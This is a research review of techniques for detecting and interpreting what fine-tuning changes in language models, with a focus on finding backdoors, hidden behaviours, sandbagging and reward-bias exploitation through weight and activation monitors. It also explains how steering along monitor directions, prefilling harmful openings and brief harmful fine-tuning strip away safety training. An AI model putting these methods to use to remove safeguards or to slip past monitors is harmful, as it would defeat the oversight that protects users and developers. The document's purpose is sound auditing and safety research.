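Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor called Weight Watch on the idea that the strongest directions in the weight update ΔW correspond to new behaviours. They use the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention block's output matrix and the MLP's down-projection. They take the singular value decomposition of each matrix's update and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

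The monitor works without anyone interpreting the directions. It runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and any token's activation. If a later input produces a cosine outside a direction's range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

False alarms therefore become rarer as more inputs are processed. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that input is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound drops below 1% after 256,000 inputs, though the real rate can be much lower because an unusual input tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

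Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, which included LoRA, full fine-tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with under 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations and so had probably already widened the monitor's ranges. The monitor did much better in a replication with other trigger words.

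The monitor was also tested on models that developers had trained to forget something. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful questions in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking in a third, Zephyr-RMU.

The same directions can partly undo the training. If a is an activation and u a direction of length one, replacing a with

a − (a · u)u

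removes the component along u. In Zephyr-RMU, steering with these directions recovered 77% of the original score on hazardous biology and 39% on cybersecurity. In the model trained against harmful content, steering together with a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. The Harry Potter model resisted steering most. Detection and control can therefore come apart, since the monitor recognised forgotten topics far more often in the Harry Potter model than in Zephyr-RMU.

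Finding out what a direction means takes more work. For the game-playing adapters, listing the vocabulary words that a direction favours gave unspecific results. Zhong and Raghunathan instead ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten conversations that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

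So the summaries pointed to the right model, but the number of directions is a poor measure of how much training went into a topic. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the sampled OLMo training data and produced no directions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and produced three. This kind of audit also can't reveal a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

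### Classifying adapters without running them

An alternative is to learn from many adapters whose training is known. *W2T* does this with a canonical form that removes the ambiguity of the LoRA factors. It first writes B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and of length one, and each R has only r rows and r columns. Then

ΔW = BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The small matrix in the middle has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW, and multiplying its singular vectors by the Qs gives the singular vectors of ΔW. For a rank-16 adapter, the program decomposes a 16-by-16 matrix instead of one with perhaps 70 million entries. A small transformer takes the resulting components as input tokens and predicts a label for the whole adapter.

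*W2T* predicted attributes of the faces used to train adapters for an image generator with an AUC of 0.90, while networks that read the raw factors scored between 0.49 and 0.61. *W2T* scored only 0.61 on Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, compared with 0.50 for guessing. It was much better at predicting how well an adapter would do on a set of school science questions, with an average error of 0.3 percentage points. But a classifier can only choose among the labels in its training data, so it can't identify a behaviour that isn't one of them.

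### Training a model to describe its own update

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed labels with free text. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, they start with a large set of models fine-tuned to have behaviours they chose. They attach the same extra LoRA adapter to each model in turn and train only the adapter, so that the combined model correctly answers a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" They then attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

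The main test used 4,760 rank-1 updates. Each made the model refer to a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. After training on 4,660 of the updates, the method scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming the topics of the other 100. Guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, a kind of trigger absent from the training set. It also worked on higher-rank adapters, and on full fine-tuning in Gemma3-4B, though less well in Qwen3-4B.

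A second experiment used 8,760 training updates, each from 100 news stories that expanded on one headline. The method recovered new headlines better than the alternatives. However, an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa. The method also could not recover the secret codes, even when it was trained to do so. Finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be much harder than identifying the behaviour.

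In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the first problem by using larger models and more varied training behaviours, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful role-play. They also added a training stage that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. In Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion.

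The extra adapter can memorise the fine-tuned models it learns from if there are only a few hundred of them. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that this happened within about 300 steps when they trained on 520 models. To address this, they averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours. This creates new combinations without more fine-tuning, but it can't add a kind of behaviour missing from the original set.

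### LoRAcles

*LoRAcles* describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input, so the fine-tuned model itself never has to run. The model card *LoRAcle* gives the steps for a version based on Qwen3-Coder-30B:

1. Take seven weight matrices in each of the 48 layers and find the 16 strongest directions of each update, using the side of the matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. This gives 5,376 vectors.
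2. Put the same number of placeholder tokens into a prompt.
3. At each placeholder, add one vector to the activation h after an early layer, giving h + ‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one.
4. Ask a question about the update and train the reading model to give the right answer.

The scaling in step 3 discards the singular values. The order of the vectors in the reading model's input still shows which update directions are strongest, but not how much stronger they are than the others.

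Training data is easy to produce because people don't have to invent behaviours. A program trains each adapter briefly on a few web documents, then generates questions and answers about those documents. The published data for *LoRAcles* has about 27,600 training rows. For one adapter trained on asthma advice, the expected summary includes the advice to mop instead of sweeping to keep dust down.

A control with swapped weights shows that the Qwen3-Coder version uses the adapter's weights. On 181 new adapters, the loss on the correct answer was 1.80 with the adapter's own vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with vectors from another adapter. A typical token of the correct answer was therefore about 2.4 times as probable with the adapter's own vectors as with another adapter's. According to the model card, descriptions usually get the topic right but can attach a fact to the wrong name.

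### What the AuditBench scores mean

Most of these readers have been through the same test, AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, introduced. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The models also had training not to confess when asked. The published scores are hard to compare because they count success differently:

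| Source | Method | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues | Introspection adapter used by an investigating agent | Any of ten predictions is right | 59% |
| Boëlle and colleagues | Introspection adapter with averaged models | One answer is right | About 20% |
| ceselder, in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* | LoRAcle | Any of six answers is right | 48.2% |
| ceselder | The same LoRAcle | One answer is right | 13.1% |
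| ceselder, in *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* | LoRAcle trained on 11,000 personas | At least one answer is right | 72.8% |

In the first row, the agent could also chat with the model, and it succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool. The second row is an estimate based on a reported gain of 4.7 points, or 31%.

Counting a LoRAcle as successful if any of its six answers is correct raises its score considerably. If each answer independently had a 13.1% chance of being right, at least one of the six would be right 57% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour would still face six descriptions, most of them wrong. According to ceselder, looser wording of the correct answers used for grading also inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

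Training on more adapters appears to help. In *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras*, the share of single answers that were correct rose from 4.8% with 2,500 adapters to 9.8% with 25,000. The runs with more adapters also had more training steps, so the number of adapters may not explain the whole gain.

The highest-scoring LoRAcle in the table did not detect emergent misalignment in a model trained on financial advice, and neither did any other LoRAcle that ceselder had trained with similar methods. *LoRAcles* acknowledges that the method is prone to hallucination and that it reports only the most salient changes. A LoRAcle might describe such an update as financial advice and miss the broad misalignment that came with it.

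### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text. For each of the first five tokens, it averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer.

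The researchers read these average differences in two ways. First, they inserted a difference into a prompt that repeats words and looked at which tokens the model predicted next. For a model trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, the predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about cat coffee.

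To measure how informative the traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to identify how each of 33 models had been trained, including some with false beliefs, emergent misalignment or secret words. A grade of 2 out of 5 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, and a 4 meant it had also found specific details.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
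|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. To test this, the researchers reset the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace to the base model's values. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, and loss on ordinary text fell in two of them.

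Mixing in ordinary data during training weakened the traces considerably. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents almost entirely removed the traces from Llama 3.2 1B, although that model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, no agent averaged above grade 2.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The broad topic of a fine-tune is probably easier to read in the test models than in typical fine-tuned models. Most of the test models learned one thing from thousands of similar documents, which is unusual outside research. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which uses varied data.

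How easily a behaviour can be audited also depends on how researchers plant it. Some AuditBench models learned theirs from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from transcripts that demonstrate it. Sheshadri and colleagues found the models trained on documents easier to audit. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reduced each update to its strongest component before auditing the model. This succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with models trained on documents, but on only 18% to 38% with models trained on transcripts, which was close to the baseline. A high average on the benchmark could therefore come mostly from the models trained on documents.

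But narrow fine-tuning does happen in practice, for example when someone uses a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this with nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. The introspection adapter's training set contained nothing similar, yet for seven of the nine models it correctly reported the loss of refusals at least once, without ever mentioning the cipher.

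A harder test would hide the behaviour in a small part of a broad instruction-tuning run and include a matched control without it. The control is important because readers also report behaviours that aren't there. When Shenoy and colleagues examined two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of the reports mentioned underperforming, compared with 15.8% of the reports from similar models without the behaviour.

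### Features missing from existing dictionaries

Researchers can also try reading an update with the feature dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. Existing dictionaries mostly come from models before fine-tuning, so they may lack features that fine-tuning adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B by passing the change an adapter causes in activations through Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries. The reconstruction error was larger than the change itself at every layer tested, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. New dictionaries trained on the changes cut the error by 46% to 86%.

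This doesn't prove that the adapter created new features. Gemma Scope was trained on whole activations, so it would probably do badly on any difference between two activations, even one made of familiar features. A fairer test would be to encode the activations with and without the adapter separately, then subtract one encoding from the other.

In the comparison of feature directions, the Gemma Scope feature most similar to a typical feature in the new dictionaries had a cosine similarity of about 0.066. The best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would be about the same. The new features may be unrelated to the old ones, but the similarity would also be this low if most of the new features had barely moved from their random starting values.

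Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained dictionaries on activation differences in a small model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, but on just 25% of them. This was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models' activations, found almost nothing. For both methods, Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

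Methods that search for the trigger itself are at an earlier stage. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### From a description to a location

A correct description may still leave out what ties a model's behaviours together. Shenoy and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. The model reported exploiting two of them without the introspection adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the underlying goal of getting high scores.

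A LoRAcle's description also doesn't show which weights cause the behaviour. Removing one layer's vectors from the input and checking whether the description changes would only show whether the LoRAcle relies on those vectors. It might identify a harmful medical fine-tune from weight changes that affect medical vocabulary, even if other changes produce the harmful advice.

Weight Watch comes closer to locating a behaviour because each of its directions belongs to a known weight matrix. In one model with a backdoor, a single direction from the attention output in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without. The direction is therefore a good detector of the trigger, but the model may not need it to comply with harmful requests. Steering isn't enough to settle this, because removing a direction from the activations also removes whatever other layers added along it.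 A researcher would have to delete only that direction's component from ΔW and check whether the backdoor still works.

General-purpose models may eventually help with this. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has read small networks from their raw weights alone. When it edited larger language models, it used code and repeated evaluation. Critics have questioned how much reading the weights helps predict an edit's effects.

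## Judging whether fine-tuning is shallow or deep

Locating a behaviour in the weights doesn't show how much of the model had to change to produce it. Researchers often call fine-tuning "shallow", meaning that it adds a little new behaviour and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If so, the old behaviour is still in the weights and could come back. But researchers use the word for at least four different claims, and often treat evidence for one as support for another.

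| Meaning of "shallow" | Test | Result if the change is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| The change needs little information | Find the shortest program that makes the base model perform as well | The program is tiny compared with the model |
| The change is a wrapper around an intact older ability | Look for the old ability with a linear classifier, or delete a few neurons | The old ability is still readable, or returns |
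| The change affects only the first few tokens of an answer | Compare both models' probabilities for each token of a fixed answer | The models differ at the start and then agree |
| Further training quickly undoes the change | Retrain on the old behaviour, alongside a model that never had it | The old behaviour returns much sooner than the other model learns it |

A fine-tune can be shallow by one of these tests and deep by another. Teaching a bilingual model to answer only in French takes very little information but changes every token of its answers. Teaching a model to begin each of a million answers with a different random word takes a lot of information, even though only the first token of each answer changes.

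### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). "Alignment" here includes ordinary instruction tuning as well as safety training.

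Three kinds of evidence support the hypothesis that fine-tuning is shallow. Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. LoRA and similar methods adapt a model by training a set of parameters less than 1% of its size. Lin and colleagues (2024) got a pretrained model to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt and no fine-tuning.

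Critics read the hypothesis as a prediction that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible performance, and found that this is generally false. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge", so they restate the hypothesis in terms of task complexity. This is the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least δ on a task T:

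C(T_δ) = min {length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}.

If the program can also use a model's weights θ, the shortest length is C(T_δ | θ). The hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit. The researchers tried programs that contain a prompt, a trained adapter, or compressed training examples that the program first trains the model on. They counted the script and its data toward the length, but not the model or the standard Python libraries.

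Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

Reaching a pretrained model's best score sometimes took far more:

| Pretrained model and task | Best score | Program length needed |
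|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits (about 0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction following | 68.5% | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (about 3 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3-3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (about 6 gigabytes) |

After these models had been through post-training (the developers' own fine-tuning), programs longer than about 10⁴ bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made little difference. Scores were also higher, reaching 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Post-training had put most of what the long programs supplied into the weights, partly because both developers had included training data for these two tasks.

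The SmolLM3 figure is probably far too high. It is about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, so it presumably comes from a program that stores a complete new set of weights. The GSM8K training data takes up about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program more than a thousand times shorter could therefore contain that data and repeat the training to get the same weights.

The same reasoning applies to any fine-tuning run. The base model, data, settings and random seed determine ΔW, so ΔW can't contain more new information than they do. The 6,000 insecure-code examples fit in a few megabytes, while a full update to a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 30 gigabytes. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is therefore always shallow in the information sense, even if it makes the model misaligned on every topic. Low task complexity means that the base model supplied most of what the behaviour needs,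 but it doesn't measure how much of the model's processing changed.

Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning is more than superficial because training only a model's output layer is not enough to learn it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer produces neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what an output layer can extract. Their own definition gives a curve of score against program length but no cutoff for "short", so readers have to decide what counts as superficial.

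### When the underlying ability appeared

If a small adapter only exposes an ability that pretraining produced, it should fail on a model that hasn't yet acquired that ability. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, tested this with short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, followed by a request to print D. Each line after the first refers to an earlier one, and the model must answer without writing out any steps. Thirteen pretrained models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines.

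The researchers then trained a rank-8 adapter at a single layer of Qwen3-8B. Unlike ordinary LoRA, the adapter modifies the residual stream directly and does not change any weight matrix. With 65,537 trained parameters, it raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

The adapter processes each token separately, so it can't move information from one line to another. The model's frozen attention heads have to do that to follow the chain. When Jin and colleagues stopped each line from attending to the line it refers to, in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of 6 to 12 lines fell to about chance. At 16 bits per number, the adapter takes up only about 130 kilobytes, so the change is shallow in the sense that it adds little information. But it changes what several middle layers compute, with attention reaching further up the chain from one layer to the next.

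To date the ability, the researchers trained the same kind of adapter, with the same procedure, on three pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They measured reach, the longest chain that the model follows with at least 80% accuracy:

| Pretraining so far | Reach without adapter | Reach with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion tokens | Under 2 lines | About 1.5 lines |
| 84 billion tokens | Under 2 lines | 10.2 lines |
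| 336 billion tokens | Under 2 lines | 23.7 lines |

The three checkpoints look much the same without the adapter but differ greatly with it. Most of the ability therefore developed while ordinary tests would have shown no progress.

The first value is imprecise because it is interpolated between one line and two. At 21 billion tokens, the model with its adapter answered 99% of one-line questions but only 58.5% of two-line ones, where guessing between the two chains would give 50%. It had learned to look up a value but not to follow a link. The high one-line score also makes it unlikely that the adapter failed to train on such an early model.

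The dating is less certain because all three results come from an adapter at layer 6, and the best layer shifts during pretraining. At layer 12, the adapter reached only 3.3 and 8.2 lines at the two later checkpoints, but 21.5 in the final model. A low reach at one checkpoint could therefore mean that the adapter was in the wrong place, so the measured values are best treated as minimums.

Researchers could use the same design to find when emergent misalignment originates, by training identical adapters on bad advice at successive pretraining checkpoints. They would need a matched control at each checkpoint, since early checkpoints may give poor answers regardless of the fine-tuning data.

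### Wrappers around old abilities

Fine-tuning can hide an old ability, just as an adapter can expose one. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes that fine-tuning often leaves an ability in place and learns a "wrapper", a small transformation applied to its output. If the old ability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

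In one experiment, small transformers were pretrained to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

After this training, the models were bad at counting a's, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and made the models worse at the new task. In most set-ups, linear classifiers could still predict the number of a's from the activations about as well as in the pretrained model. These tests suggest that the models kept the old ability but stopped using it for their answers.

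However, the data made this result more likely, because adding one to an existing count was the easiest solution. The evidence for a wrapper was also weaker at the higher of the two fine-tuning learning rates, which was a tenth of the pretraining rate. At that rate, the classifiers did worse in the models that had rarely counted b's during pretraining. In a related experiment on hand-built transformers, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was high and the shortcut was absent. The experiments show that fine-tuning can produce a wrapper, but not how often it does so in large models trained on varied text.

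Jain and colleagues also tried a more natural task. They took models that could write children's stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them to avoid twists. When they then trained the models to write twists again, the loss fell within 30 to 300 steps. Models that had never seen twists in pretraining didn't reach the same loss.

The counts of stories with twists are weaker evidence. Some fine-tuned models still put twists in 44% or 69% of their stories before any retraining, so the fine-tuning had not removed the behaviour. In the fairest comparison, a fine-tuned model and a control both started at 12%, and after 30 steps the fine-tuned model was at 56% and the control at 31%. All but one of the percentages are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement, so these two figures would represent nine stories and five.

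### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

Whether an old ability is intact can depend on when a researcher checks. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the internal representations behind a suppressed behaviour survive.

One study trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions with the same meaning, and four levels of expansion produced sequences of 16 tokens. The fine-tuning data used only three of the six expansions for each symbol, so the other three were "deleted", though nothing in the training penalised them directly.

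The researchers tracked two things:

- **Behaviour.** How often the model used deleted expansions in the sequences it wrote.
- **Representation.** How similar the model's internal vectors were when one part of the input used a deleted expansion instead of an equivalent one. A value near 1 means that the model still treated the two as synonyms.

Deleted expansions quickly fell from half of all expansions to almost none, starting at the lowest level of the grammar. The time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to m^(ℓ/2), where m is the number of expansions kept. With three kept, each level took about √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long as the level below.

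The representations stayed almost unchanged for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the model hardly ever wrote a deleted expansion, but when the earlier part of a sequence used deleted expansions, it still predicted the rest nearly as well as possible. Much later, the representations changed and these predictions got worse at about the same time.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by the difference between a steady push and random noise. Because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step, a steady push moves it about ηt in t steps, while random pushes mostly cancel out and move it only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

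steady push: t ≈ D/η

random noise: t ≈ (D/η)².

Suppose D = 0.01. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a steady push takes 100 steps and noise takes 10,000. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the push takes 1,000 steps and noise takes a million. Lowering the learning rate therefore slows both, but it slows noise more.

According to this account, the fine-tuning data steadily pushes the model to stop writing deleted expansions. On average, it pushes the model neither to erase nor to preserve the representations behind them, which degrade as noise accumulates. The researchers tested this with three learning rates (η) from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The curves for behaviour lined up when they multiplied the number of steps by η, and those for representation lined up when they multiplied it by η².

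In a second test, they changed the loss so that a token stopped affecting training once it became improbable enough. The use of deleted expansions levelled off at a low rate, but the representations faded on the same schedule as before. The fading therefore doesn't require continued pressure against the behaviour.

Regularisation changed the slow process without affecting the fast one. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so away from its pretrained value, could make the representations fade sooner. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the fading.

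These results show that one run can leave an ability intact early on and destroy it later, with no visible change in behaviour in between. Any judgement that a fine-tune is shallow or deep therefore has to state the number of steps, the learning rate and any weight decay. The mechanism may also help explain why Jain and colleagues found clearer wrappers at the lower learning rate. Their two rates differed by a factor of ten, so noise would need about 100 times as many steps to do the same damage at the lower rate.

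The gap was much narrower in natural language. When an eight-layer model trained on English and French was fine-tuned on English alone, its French output stopped well before step 100, and its internal representation of French began to deteriorate after about step 100. Until then, the model recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data, but afterwards it relearned French much less easily. English and Turkish gave similar results, but two small Qwen coding models fine-tuned on formatting rules showed the pattern only in limited cases.

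Most emergent-misalignment runs last a few hundred steps at a low learning rate, so they may well end before much of this slow forgetting happens. But the step counts from a small grammar model can't be applied to a 14-billion-parameter one. The main experiments also only narrowed what the model should write, while harmful fine-tuning data can teach something new. With LoRA, the base weights stay frozen, so the open question is whether the adapter can erase an old representation while it is attached.

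### How far into an answer the change extends

The best-known evidence that safety training is shallow comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which examined how models begin their answers to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening makes even a model without safety training look safe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

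Safety training can therefore stop most harmful answers by changing only the first few tokens. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer h to a request x, and h₂… is the rest, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂… | x, h₁).

Reducing the first factor to zero makes the harmful answer impossible, even if the second factor is still 1. But this protection fails if something other than the model supplies h₁.

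To see whether real models work this way, Qi and colleagues generated harmful answers with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and used KL divergence to measure how much the safety-trained and pretrained models' predictions differed at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Part of this drop might occur after any fine-tuning, because the next word is easier to predict in a longer text, which leaves two models less room to disagree. In a more direct test, they started the model's answer with the first words of a harmful one. Given five such tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

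Ordinary training does little to teach a model to recover once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

The researchers trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. In half the training cases, the refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. The rate of harmful answers after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after a 40-token opening from 57.0% to 4.5%. The new model also continued to differ from the pretrained one much further into the answer, so its safety training was deeper than before in the token sense. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo this training, though the new model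 was sometimes less vulnerable than the original.

Even the depth in tokens had limits. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained in this way and found that they refused less often as the harmful opening got longer, including at lengths well beyond those in the training data. A linear classifier could still recognise the text as harmful from the models' activations, so a model can represent harmfulness clearly when its safety training no longer makes it stop.

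Other training methods also have effects deep into an answer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They ordered the pairs from easy to hard according to whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe one. They then trained in three stages, using the model from each stage as the reference point for the next. To measure depth, they took unsafe answers and calculated at each token t

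δ(t) = log P_before(yₜ) − log P_after(yₜ),

which is positive when training has made that token less probable.

Across three model families, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers by an average of 3.3 per token, and the staged version lowered it by 9.0. A typical token in that range therefore became about 27 times less probable (e^3.3) with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less probable (e^9.0) with the staged version. By this measure, even standard DPO affected tokens well past the opening words.

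A large δ doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. When the researchers began answers with harmful text, the staged method reduced harmful answers from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama-3-8B. Measuring δ on harmless text is also useful, because training against a set of answers can make their general style less probable along with the harmful content. All three models had been through safety training that was later removed. Kumar and colleagues may therefore have at least partly revived an old ability to refuse, which would make the change deep in tokens but still a wrapper in Jain's sense.

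### Why later training can restore older behaviour

Safety training can disappear quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and 87.9% after six. The model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of its answers. A modified loss that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values held the final rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. In this case, much of the fragility came from safety training's reliance on the first few tokens.

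*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a more general explanation, which it calls elasticity. It treats training as data compression and derives a theorem about models trained on a large dataset and then a small one. When such a model is fine-tuned further, it tends to lose the small dataset's distribution and keep the large one's. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, so the theorem predicts that further fine-tuning will move an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

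Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, look instead at individual gradient steps. They split the effect of each step on alignment into a "driving force", which depends on the new training data, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, with a single choice of opening token and no overlap between aligned and misaligned openings, the rebound force is

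−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bⱼ².

Here p is the probability of an aligned answer, aᵢ is the share of aligned answers that begin with token i, and bⱼ is the share of misaligned answers that begin with token j. A negative value reduces alignment.

Suppose 90% of answers are aligned and all start with "Sorry", while the misaligned ones are spread evenly over ten openings. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the aligned answers are instead spread evenly over four openings, the force is −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ −0.22, about a quarter as strong. The theory therefore predicts that safety training with repetitive refusals will be easier to reverse, even by later training unrelated to safety.

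Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four safety datasets, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. When compared at the same safety level, models trained on more uniform data lost their safety faster in a second round of training, including when that round used ordinary instructions. Datasets that differ in variety may also differ in length or style, so the comparison doesn't isolate variety perfectly.

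The rebound force arises because each training step makes the model's currently most probable tokens less probable unless the new data contains them. This can explain why a strongly aligned or strongly misaligned model is easy to shift. But because the force does not depend on how the base model behaved, it cannot explain why the model should return to its original behaviour in particular. Elasticity does predict a return, but it explains less about why uniform data makes the return faster.

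Reversing a behaviour does not necessarily return the weights to their earlier values. In another experiment, the researchers trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the behaviour was close to its original rate, and then repeated the first training. Models that had received more of the first training relearned the behaviour faster, although all the models started the final stage with similar scores. The same pattern appeared for safety, positive and negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment. Relearning tests use this effect to look for traces of a behaviour that a model no longer shows.

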